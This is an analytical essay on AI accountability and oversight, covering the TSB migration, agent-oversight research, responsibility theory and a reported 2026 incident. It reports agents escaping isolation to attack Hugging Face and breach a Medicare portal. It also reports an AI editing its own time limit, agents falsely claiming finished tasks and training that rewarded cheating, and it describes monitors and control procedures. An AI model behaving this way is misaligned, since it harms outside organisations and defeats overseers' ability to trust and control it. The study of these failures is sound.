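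These experiments show how easily delegation weakens a person's sense of responsibility, which is consistent with Davies's idea of a sink. They don't show whether accountability restores it, because nobody had to justify the instructions to a forum. They do suggest that a manager should have to answer to a forum for the goal as well as the outcome, because someone who sets a vague goal can profit from the machine's dishonesty without asking for it.

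### Paper trails and scapegoats

Critics of personal accountability expect frightened managers to protect themselves by keeping records. In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) distinguishes auditability, where someone can reconstruct how an organisation reached a decision, from accountability, where a person can justify it. He thinks organisations are getting better at auditability and worse at accountability. In his example, an employer rejects a job applicant with the help of AI. The data scientist, the recruiter, the manager and the compliance officer can each document their own part, but none of them can answer for the whole decision.

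The TSB documents contain a real example of what his essay illustrates with invented ones. Each executive signed a statement that their part of the bank was ready, with supporting evidence in an online archive. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the statements were identical, apart from an additional paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's. It is hard to believe that every executive independently reached the same view in the same words.

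The best reply to the critics is that his paperwork didn't protect Abarca. He had a letter from the supplier and contracts that complied with the PRA's rules, but the PRA held that these weren't enough without further investigation or challenge. Empty documents are less useful when a regulator looks at what a manager did with them. Good records can also help clear a manager who deserves it, by showing that he asked the difficult question and got a convincing answer.

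The reply is incomplete, because the PRA built its case against Abarca partly on papers that he and TSB had kept. Its findings against him concern the supervision of SABIS, not the decision to test only one data centre, which nobody wrote down. A cynical manager might conclude that it is safer to agree on risky decisions in conversation. The PRA fined the bank partly for that undocumented decision and insists that managers record such decisions, but it would have to punish individuals for missing records to remove the temptation.

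The other worry is that the named manager becomes a scapegoat. Abarca wasn't a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because he had far more control over the migration than the safety driver in Tempe had over Uber's software or staffing. But some of the failures the Prudential Regulation Authority identified involved much more than his own conduct. TSB's list of 22 programme risks stayed the same from December 2016 until the migration, and none explicitly covered the risk that SABIS would do its job badly. It also appears that nobody discussed the departures from the testing plan with the board in enough depth. Fining one man could have given the impression that these failures were his mistakes.

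Defenders can point out that the bank paid a much larger fine for those failures, and that other senior managers had statements of their own. This rebuts the charge of scapegoating only if regulators are willing to pursue those managers too. There is also a tension in the PRA's position. It warns banks against concentrating the expertise for a complex project in one person, yet a regime that makes one person answer for the technology may lead colleagues to leave it to him. Boards can reduce this risk by reading the supplier's letter themselves.

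### Who answers for a bank's AI?

*AI in financial services* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that about three quarters of UK financial firms use AI and that the UK has no AI-specific rules for them. The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan to add any and would rely on existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime. Most respondents to an earlier consultation by regulators thought the existing framework was adequate for AI.

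In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, in which it criticised regulators for waiting to see what would happen. According to Linklaters, the committee thought this approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI. The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the criticism in April, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They replied that existing frameworks already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. By then the FCA had begun the Mills Review, its own inquiry into AI in retail finance.

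The regulators are right that the existing rules apply. The PRA's notice says that senior managers can't outsource their responsibilities, and that principle holds whether the supplier runs a database or a language model. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue more generally in *Redrawing the AI Map* that a firm can hand work to an AI agent while the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility stay where they were. They expect firms to keep control of these whenever an output is expensive to verify or responsibility for it is hard to transfer. They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when staff put business rules into an agent's instructions and nobody owns, tests or updates them. A bank could deal with some of this by including those instructions in a senior manager's statement of responsibilities.

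The committee's request still makes sense, because it isn't obvious what counts as reasonable steps for AI. SABIS could have told Abarca which tests it had finished. The supplier of a credit-scoring model can also report its tests, but it may be unable to predict how the model will treat an unusual applicant, and may depend on another company's model that it can't inspect. The head of lending, the chief risk officer and the chief information officer might each reasonably believe one of the others was responsible for asking the supplier about these problems.

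If regulators give no guidance, managers will find out what was reasonable only after something fails, and will in effect be judged by results. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that judging people this way leads to worse decisions. A detailed checklist would have the opposite fault, since managers would know exactly what the regulator wanted to see. Guidance could avoid both problems by describing what a manager has to find out and leaving the method open. For a lending model, that might include how often it rejects people who would have repaid, how the bank knows, and who can withdraw the model if that rate rises.

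## AI agents at work: from watching to setting terms

A manager who answers for a lending model knows that it turns an application into a score. An AI agent is harder to answer for because it decides how to reach the goal it is given. The user states the goal in ordinary language, a language model turns it into a plan, and connected software carries out the plan by running code, editing files or sending messages. The user therefore delegates both the work and the decisions about how to do it.

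Companies that sell agents often rely on the user to supervise them. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", since the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a user can have both powers and still be unable to supervise an agent. They base this on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks.

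### The right answer by the wrong method

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin of error, so it passed. When the scientists checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

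Suppose an agent has to find the average speed of five flies that move at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres per second. The average is 10, so an agent that measures only the third fly gets the right answer. If it measures only the fifth, its answer is 60 percent too high. Someone who checks only the output can't tell whether the agent used all five speeds or happened to pick the right fly.

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. The agent can misread the goal, make a bad plan or depart from a good one. Another of their examples is the "AI Scientist", a system from the company Sakana AI that ran experiments under a time limit. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

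They think effective oversight of an agent has four components, which would apply to the fruit-fly test as follows.

| Component | What the overseer needs | In the fruit-fly test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it fails | Know that it may replace the standard method with a shortcut |
| Observation | A view of its steps and assumptions that a person can interpret | See which flies' data it used |
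| Control | Ways to limit and direct its work | Require it to average each fly separately |
| Intervention | The chance to stop, correct or undo its work in time | Rerun the analysis before anyone relies on it |

In the systems they observed, builders mostly offered intervention and sometimes control, and neglected the other two. Adding an approval prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done, but a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it.

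### Auditing, monitoring and steering

A user can audit an agent's work afterwards, monitor it while it runs or steer it before it starts. Auditing caught the fruit-fly error, but it can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words per minute. Asking an agent to summarise its reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because these summaries are often incomplete or wrong.

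Someone monitoring an agent must interpret the same kind of material while the agent keeps acting. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that an expert can read quickly. In another of the laboratory's tests, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. The two legs alternate when a fly walks, so lines that rose and fell together would reveal a serious mistake.

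He also described a mistake that may not show up in the graph. The programming language Python numbers list items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but the labels no longer match the movement.

Steering includes limiting which files and tools the agent can use and guiding its method. The scientists debated how much guidance to give. A sparse prompt left the agent to guess at the method, while a detailed one risked doing part of the task for it. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. An ordinary user also has to spend time writing the prompt, and loses much of the benefit of delegating if they spell out every step.

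The scientists were looking for failures in test tasks, so this fieldwork can't show how often agents fail in everyday use. They also examined the agents' work mainly after each run, which makes the evidence on auditing stronger than the evidence on live monitoring. Still, even these experts, who had time to check, at first believed that the fruit-fly analysis had succeeded.

### Tired and out of practice

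Most users have less time than these scientists. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user has to get the work done while judging whether each step is safe. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell et al. cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

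They also expect overseers to lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned in the 1980s. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may no longer notice that an important clause is missing, and a newly qualified colleague may never have learned to. An overseer may therefore become unable to do the job even if the agent hasn't changed.

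Agents might adapt to inattentive users. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired users approve anything with a confident summary, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more confident summaries and give users less reason to look further. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and report no experiment demonstrating it.

The evidence for skill loss is indirect too. Much of it concerns other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or relies on people's reports of their own attention. People learned when to trust search engines, so they may also learn when to trust agents. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. Both points make adaptation harder, but they don't rule it out for someone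 who uses the same agent for the same task every day.

Some of their remedies work even when the overseer's judgment is failing. An employer can rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether they notice. It can also make sure that reviewers don't personally gain from approving the work. Measuring how long each review takes is riskier, because staff may leave the page open longer. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

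Passi and Singh divide the work of supporting overseers between builders and deployers. Builders should, for example, let a user click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Deployers should give overseers enough time, as well as the authority to halt the agent or revoke its access. Before adopting an agent, they should also secure the right to see its logs after an incident and have someone independent assess it. That last duty would help a forum as much as an overseer. Builders have a commercial reason to limit their support for overseers, though, since Mitchell and colleagues report early signs that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

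### The secretary agent

Better support makes reviewers more effective, but it doesn't reduce the number of actions an agent takes. Baum and colleagues therefore want overseers to do much of their work before and after the agent acts. In this approach, which they call anticipatory oversight, overseers set and revise the terms under which an agent works instead of judging each action as it happens.

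They imagine the head of a research group who lets an agent manage her professional correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and declining unimportant requests. If she had to approve every action, she would save little time.

Each time the agent declines a meeting, its reason seems sound, such as a slot that is already taken or a topic that is peripheral. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the meetings it declines are with students who need supervision. The group head cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has a good reason to ask for it, then to another, until half a dozen people have a confidential draft. In the language of meaningful human control, the agent tracks her immediate reasons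 but not her long-term commitments.

Baum and colleagues start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated systems, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring becomes harder as the machine becomes more autonomous, so Baum and colleagues put more weight on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards.

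Good managers already delegate to people like this. A human secretary, however, picks up professional norms from colleagues, and the group head can ask whether he sees why supervision matters. An agent might give an excellent answer to that question and carry on declining students. She therefore has to make her commitments explicit in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, and hers might look like this:

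| Content | What it settles | The group head's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what takes priority | Keep correspondence moving, but put supervision ahead of media requests |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, data and contacts are allowed | Propose meeting times freely, but never send unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | Values and commitments to weigh when no rule settles the case | Students depend on her advice, and collaborators expect confidentiality |
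| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision back | Ask before declining the same student twice |

The agent has to treat the considerations as reasons that other reasons can outweigh. She may want it to decline unsolicited media requests, for instance, but not one from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. She could add an exception for him, but she could never list every exception. The escalation triggers put the human back in the loop, but only in circumstances she has chosen.

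An agenda also needs something to make the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to such reasons, build limits into it, or surround it with controls such as restricted network access. Software can enforce the ban on sending unpublished work fairly easily by blocking the files, but whether the agent shows enough concern for students depends on how well it weighs reasons.

### The cycle, and the hours it takes

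The group head specifies the agenda, lets the agent run and then inspects what it did. She may find a commitment she never thought to write down, or a conflict the agenda didn't settle. Students and collaborators may also object to something she considered acceptable. She then revises the agenda, and the cycle starts again. Baum and colleagues call this process a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

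This partly solves the biologists' problem with prompts, because they don't have to anticipate every shortcut before the first run. Once they find that the agent used one fly, they can tell it to average each fly separately next time. The first result is still wrong, which does no harm in a test, but the group head can't unsend a manuscript. For actions she can't reverse, she needs triggers that make the agent ask too often rather than too rarely, though too many triggers would bring back approval fatigue.

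Inspection also takes more time than it first appears. Suppose the agent handles 1,600 items in a 40-hour week, and 12 of them are refusals to students. Reading everything at 30 seconds an item would take more than 13 hours. Reading a random 5 percent would take 40 minutes, but she would have a better than even chance of seeing none of the 12 refusals and only about a 12 percent chance of seeing two or more. A report that grouped refusals by type of correspondent would show the pattern immediately. But someone would have to think of that grouping first, and she forgot to tell the agent about students because she takes supervision for granted.

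Baum and colleagues accept that a principal who has to do all this without support will fail in practice. They want tools that lighten the work, and they want employers to treat inspection as a necessary part of the job. Anticipatory oversight therefore needs much of the organisational support that Passi and Singh recommend for watching agents directly.

### Is setting the agenda already a way of being responsible?

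Discussions of AI often treat oversight and responsibility separately, first designing the controls and then asking who should answer if they fail. Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight already contains an answer. Their argument has three premises:

1. People have a duty, which comes with their role, to guard against the harms that their activities may cause others. Drivers must guard against collisions, for example, and surgeons against injuring patients.
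2. The agenda expresses what the principal's role already requires. The group head had duties of confidentiality and supervision before she had an agent.
3. When the activity is delegating to an agent, guarding against harm consists in specifying, monitoring and refining the terms on which the agent acts.

They conclude that setting and maintaining the agenda fulfils her duty, rather than merely helping her fulfil it. Doing so only as a formality does not fulfil it. The argument doesn't excuse anyone else, since the company that built the agent has its own duties.

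The third premise is the most doubtful. The group head could also protect her students by telling them to phone if the agent turns them away, or by keeping their messages out of its reach. Baum and colleagues can treat keeping messages out of reach as an authorisation boundary. Telling students to phone is harder to include, because it changes what the students do rather than the terms on which the agent acts. They could widen "agenda" to cover every sensible precaution, but the premise would then be nearly tautological.

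Even if the two aren't strictly identical, the argument implies that the group head can't leave the agent's settings to somebody else as a technical matter, because choosing them is part of supervising her students. She also shouldn't use an agent she can't oversee. Baum and colleagues require a system that can represent her reasons as reasons, let her compare its conduct with them, and reliably adopt her revisions. They doubt that current systems meet these requirements, and cite a study in which researchers provoked eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They want organisations to defer high-risk uses if the requirements can't be met.

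### Owing an answer without being at fault

Following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, Baum and colleagues hold that what a person must guard against determines what they have to answer for later. The group head can't dismiss a student's complaint by saying she never saw the refusals. She gave up control of individual messages when she delegated them, so she has to answer for whether her agenda and inspections were good enough for someone in her position.

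Like the lender that froze an account, she might have a justification or an excuse. A grant deadline would justify the pattern if it really had to come before every refused meeting. She would have an excuse if she couldn't reasonably have known that the agent would treat students as low priority, but not if a colleague had warned her.

Suppose instead that she set a good agenda and inspected the agent's work carefully, but it leaked a manuscript in a way nobody had seen before. Under the theory of strict moral answerability, she still owes her collaborator an answer. *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) developed this theory from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child in an accident although he was driving carefully. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener writes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard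 against that type of harm. The driver meets both conditions, so the child's parents may ask him to explain what happened.

The driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, though that would not be a defence to strict liability. His answer can be little more than acknowledging what happened and assuring the parents that he did his best.

Kiener supports this with the philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when someone fails to do it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to protect the child. He can no longer do that, so he should do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents instead of dismissing the death as bad luck.

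A passer-by could offer the parents kindness too, but they couldn't demand that a passer-by explain how he had been driving. This gives some support to the view that the driver owes them something more specific than kindness. Kiener presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof.

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. In his view, people are answerable for harm only when it reflects their judgment, so that it makes sense for them to reconsider how they decide. A driver who was as careful as possible has nothing to reconsider. He adds that answerability requires a chance, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what one did. The driver had no such chance, because he couldn't have foreseen the accident.

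Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to avoid the child at the last moment, but he had an earlier chance to take precautions, such as checking his brakes. The reason for checking them was to avoid hitting people, so he was already responding to the reason that applied at the moment of the accident. The group head had the same kind of opportunity each time she revised her agenda.

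Shoemaker could accept all this and still say that she must answer for her precautions but not for the leak. This would make little difference to the collaborator, who could ask either way what she did to protect the manuscript. It matters more in deciding whether she should acknowledge the leak as hers and apologise.

The reply also depends on how broadly one describes the harm. She could take precautions against leaks in general without foreseeing this one. But if an agent causes a type of harm that nobody in her role had reason to guard against, she had no obligation to guard against it, and these two conditions don't make her answerable. Unpredictable agents are the most likely to cause such harm, so strict answerability may leave part of the responsibility gap open in the cases that worry people most.

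### Too many people to ask

When the two conditions are met, many people usually meet them. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for clear conditions. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

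Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, along with any testers, designers and regulators who contributed to it. He excludes people whose mistakes made no difference, such as the engineer of a faulty backup system that was never used. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

People who worry about a responsibility gap may find this unsatisfying, because they want to know whom to blame. Kiener answers that a gap exists only if a needed kind of responsibility is missing. He doubts that a fair practice of demanding answers would leave much need for blame, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. Strict answerability may well close the gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability. But it gives people no one to blame when nobody is culpable, and it doesn't by itself pay for a victim's medical treatment.

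Kiener argues that having many responsible people creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold everyone answerable and unjust to pick out a few arbitrarily. In a later paper, Baum, Kiener and colleagues call the problem tractable, since the responsible people exist and only the order in which they should answer remains to be decided.

An order needn't be arbitrary, since victims might first approach those who bear more responsibility, as Kiener suggests. Someone could also volunteer, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable without treating them unfairly. *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) develops this idea of taking responsibility at greater length. Gong (2025) would give responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control and expected to benefit from it. Gong proposes this for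 cases where nobody seems responsible, but it could also help rank people who are.

By Gong's test, the group head is a natural choice to ask first, since she handed over her correspondence to save time. She can explain her agenda, but she may not know why the agent misapplied it. A workable rule for who must answer, and in what order, would therefore also have to require the company that built the agent to tell her or the student what it knows.

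### People without standing and principals who aren't people

A student in the research group can ask the group head for an answer in person, but a stranger whose private information passes through the agent may not even know that the agent exists. Baum and colleagues hold that someone entitled to an answer is still entitled to it when the principal can't reconstruct what the agent did. They admit, however, that affected people also need institutions that recognise their standing, and the resources to use it, and that the account doesn't provide either.

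The paperwork can also create an illusion of control. A company could keep a polished agenda and full inspection records without anyone checking the agent's conduct against them. TSB's executives similarly signed nearly identical statements that their parts of the bank were ready. Baum and colleagues claim only that their requirements make this illusion detectable, so someone independent would still have to read the records and look for it.

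The theory's most serious limit is that it covers only a single human principal. It leaves out agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share oversight, and principals that are institutions. Much workplace use of agents falls into these categories. At a bank, the head of lending might set the agent's purposes, the IT department its authorisation boundaries, and a supplier its built-in limits. If the agent caused harm, it wouldn't be obvious which of them had the earlier chance to prevent it, or whether each had only part of that chance.

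A bank could reduce this difficulty by naming one senior manager as the owner of the agenda. The theory would then apply fairly well to that manager, provided she had the power to change the terms. Baum and colleagues note that a principal's agenda partly reproduces constraints from her employer and regulators. If the manager can't slow the agent down because the bank has promised investors lower costs, she will have to answer for terms that other people set.

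### From a moral duty to a forum

Anticipatory oversight keeps part of the oversight frame workable because it gives people a job they can do when they can't keep up with an agent. Some of that work prevents harm directly. For example, a block on sending unpublished files works no matter how tired the group head is. Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, and that writing the agenda could fall to the deployer under Article 26.

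Their account also moves towards accountability, because other people can use the agenda to judge the principal. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes responsibility for past actions, a duty of care, and an obligation to justify oneself, and says the debate about AI has focused mainly on the first. Anticipatory oversight connects the other two. The group head has a duty of care for her students' supervision, and the agenda is a large part of what she must justify to them.

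This is not yet accountability by Bovens's definition. Baum and colleagues explain why the supervisor has a moral duty to answer the student's questions, but they don't set up a body that could question her and impose consequences if she fails to answer.

The university could let students appeal a refused meeting to another professor, who could read the agenda and the agent's logs and require changes. Appeals would also improve oversight, because a student whom the agent has turned away three times knows about a pattern that the group head would probably miss in her weekly sample.

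## The 2026 breaches by OpenAI's agents: who answered, and to whom

A student whom an agent keeps turning away may notice a problem before the people it acts for do. Something similar happened on a far larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

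### Two breaches and two delays

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several models, including a research model it didn't plan to release, could carry out cyberattacks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated got past their restrictions, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

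The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes what followed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July set off an investigation, which found evidence on 20 July that the intrusion had come from OpenAI itself. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

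The second breach happened before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI discovered it only because that attack had led it to review old test runs. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates, in Australian time, from documents tabled in Parliament.

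| Date | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable |
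| About 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |

For up to 54 days nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach, which was a failure of oversight. For at least 29 more days OpenAI knew and didn't tell the agency. Under a rule requiring notice within, say, 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to tell the agency by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The rule would not have shortened the time before discovery, because it applies only once the company has noticed the breach.

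### What a person could have caught

Nobody could have supervised the agents in July by reading what they wrote. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of nearly ten a minute. The attack also grew quickly, with hundreds of agents joining within hours on Saturday, 11 July.

But people had earlier chances to stop it, and these didn't require fast reading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent breaking its restrictions in late May. On 4 July, agents caused an outage in OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company paused some evaluations while it made repairs. As at TSB, the people who had doubts were not the ones who made the decision. The leaders handling the outage didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen, and on 7 July OpenAI approved a restart. In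 Baum and Laux's terms, whoever gave that approval was a gate, since the tests would not have resumed without it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning and flag misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after the attack, when it knew what the monitors should look for. Still, many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor would probably have caught something.

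Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. Staff who are unsure must therefore stop the agents, whereas before the attack the agents kept running unless someone objected. This improves oversight, but every false alarm will interrupt expensive research, so staff will be tempted to make the alerts less sensitive.

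### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI investigated itself with help from outside security advisers and published its findings on 26 August. It also invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment from the company, and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning.

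OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that they couldn't disclose, and they stated that it had not. One redaction they mention concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

The investigation's scope limited it more than the redactions did. Wijk and colleagues asked which models took part, what the agents did and why they joined in. They did not assess how OpenAI had investigated the attack or whether its planned fixes would work, and the earlier incidents during training were also outside their scope. The independent account is therefore mostly about the agents, and OpenAI itself provided the account of the company. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB examined Uber's staffing and safety culture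 and recommended changes.

Even within this scope, Wijk and colleagues couldn't read everything. They had AI agents do most of the analysis, which came to well over a thousand pages, and checked what they could. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its work but say they might have missed some. A forum that has to judge a large group of agents may therefore depend on other agents to tell it what happened, and it needs some way to check them.

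Investigating by invitation has advantages. The researchers arrived while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and staff made time for their questions. People may be more candid with visitors who can't punish them, which is also a reason for keeping blame out of accident investigations. Wijk and colleagues call the investigation an excellent precedent, but the next company can decline to follow it, or offer less. METR has since called for fuller independent investigations, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. These would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether a developer's fixes address the causes.

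OpenAI is fairly frank in its own account, which says that one training run reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The company had also given the agents very large budgets for these tasks and weaker safeguards than its customers get. Forlini points out that the account omits the exact instructions researchers gave the agents. OpenAI didn't reply when she asked about the omission.

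These admissions matter because OpenAI also says, correctly, that no human directed the attack. Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a system autonomous can end an explanation too early. An agent may act without step-by-step instructions, but people chose its training and permissions and decided to run it. OpenAI has to answer for those choices even if nobody there wanted the result.

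### Questions in Parliament

On 6 October, the Australian Parliament's joint committee on AI publicly questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who had flown in from the United States. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

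The government had to explain itself too. In November, at a senator's request, the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They showed that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

American forums have been slower to produce anything public. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. Reuters reported the same month that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it isn't simply a response to the breach. A Senate inquiry can expose misconduct but can't fine anyone, whereas the Commission can demand documents and sue a company.

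The two breaches meet the requirements of Bovens's definition of accountability to different degrees.

| Element | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to explain | Apparently missing when OpenAI published its August report | Uncertain: the government is considering mandatory reports of AI-related security incidents |
| Explanation | Voluntary: OpenAI's report | Voluntary and late: an email after 83 days, then Kwon's evidence |
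| Questions | Voluntary in August, on terms OpenAI set; a Senate inquiry opened in September | Present: a public hearing |
| Judgment | Mostly OpenAI's judgment of itself | Present but informal: the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable" |
| Consequences | Mostly self-imposed so far | Possible: a legal review and new legislation |

OpenAI imposed substantial consequences on itself. It paused some training of its latest models, locked away the research model and delayed its largest planned training run. The week before the Australian hearing, it said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing past incidents. Because OpenAI chose these measures itself, it can also decide when it has done enough.

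By 1 December, the Medicare breach in Australia had led to a government task force and a rapid review by several agencies, and had strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. None of these penalises OpenAI. In October, the government was still considering whether the company had broken Australian law. The Australian process counts as accountability if, as Bovens thinks, accountability needs only a realistic prospect of consequences. It remains soft accountability on Jonathan Fox's stricter scale, because the committee obtained answers but no sanction or compensation has followed.

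The two incidents also show how accountability can improve oversight. Because the attack on Hugging Face had become public, OpenAI had to look for other breaches, and that is how it found the Medicare one. It has since extended its review to tests going back to November 2025.

### A theorem about accountability

It was easy to tell which company should answer for these agents, because OpenAI had built them and was running them. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, argue that some arrangements of people and AI agents leave no acceptable way to assign responsibility at all. They call a group of people and agents that act together a human-agent collective, and they offer a mathematical proof. It uses the following terms:

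- **Mixed cycle:** a loop of influence that includes at least one person and one AI agent. An agent's advice affects a doctor, for example, and the doctor's notes affect the agent's next piece of advice.
- **Executive autonomy:** the probability that an agent does something outside the range its human supervisor would approve.
- **Epistemic autonomy:** the share of the information in an agent's beliefs that its supervisor's beliefs don't contain.
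- **Compound autonomy:** executive autonomy multiplied by epistemic autonomy. The theorem uses the lowest value among the AI agents in mixed cycles.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four requirements, or axioms, for dividing responsibility for an outcome. Only those who helped cause the outcome may bear a share. Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome. At least one share must be more than trivial. The shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

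The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour combines a part that follows human wishes with a part that follows the agent's own private information. It assumes that influence around the loop settles into one stable pattern, and that a member of the group can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if that member helps to cause it.

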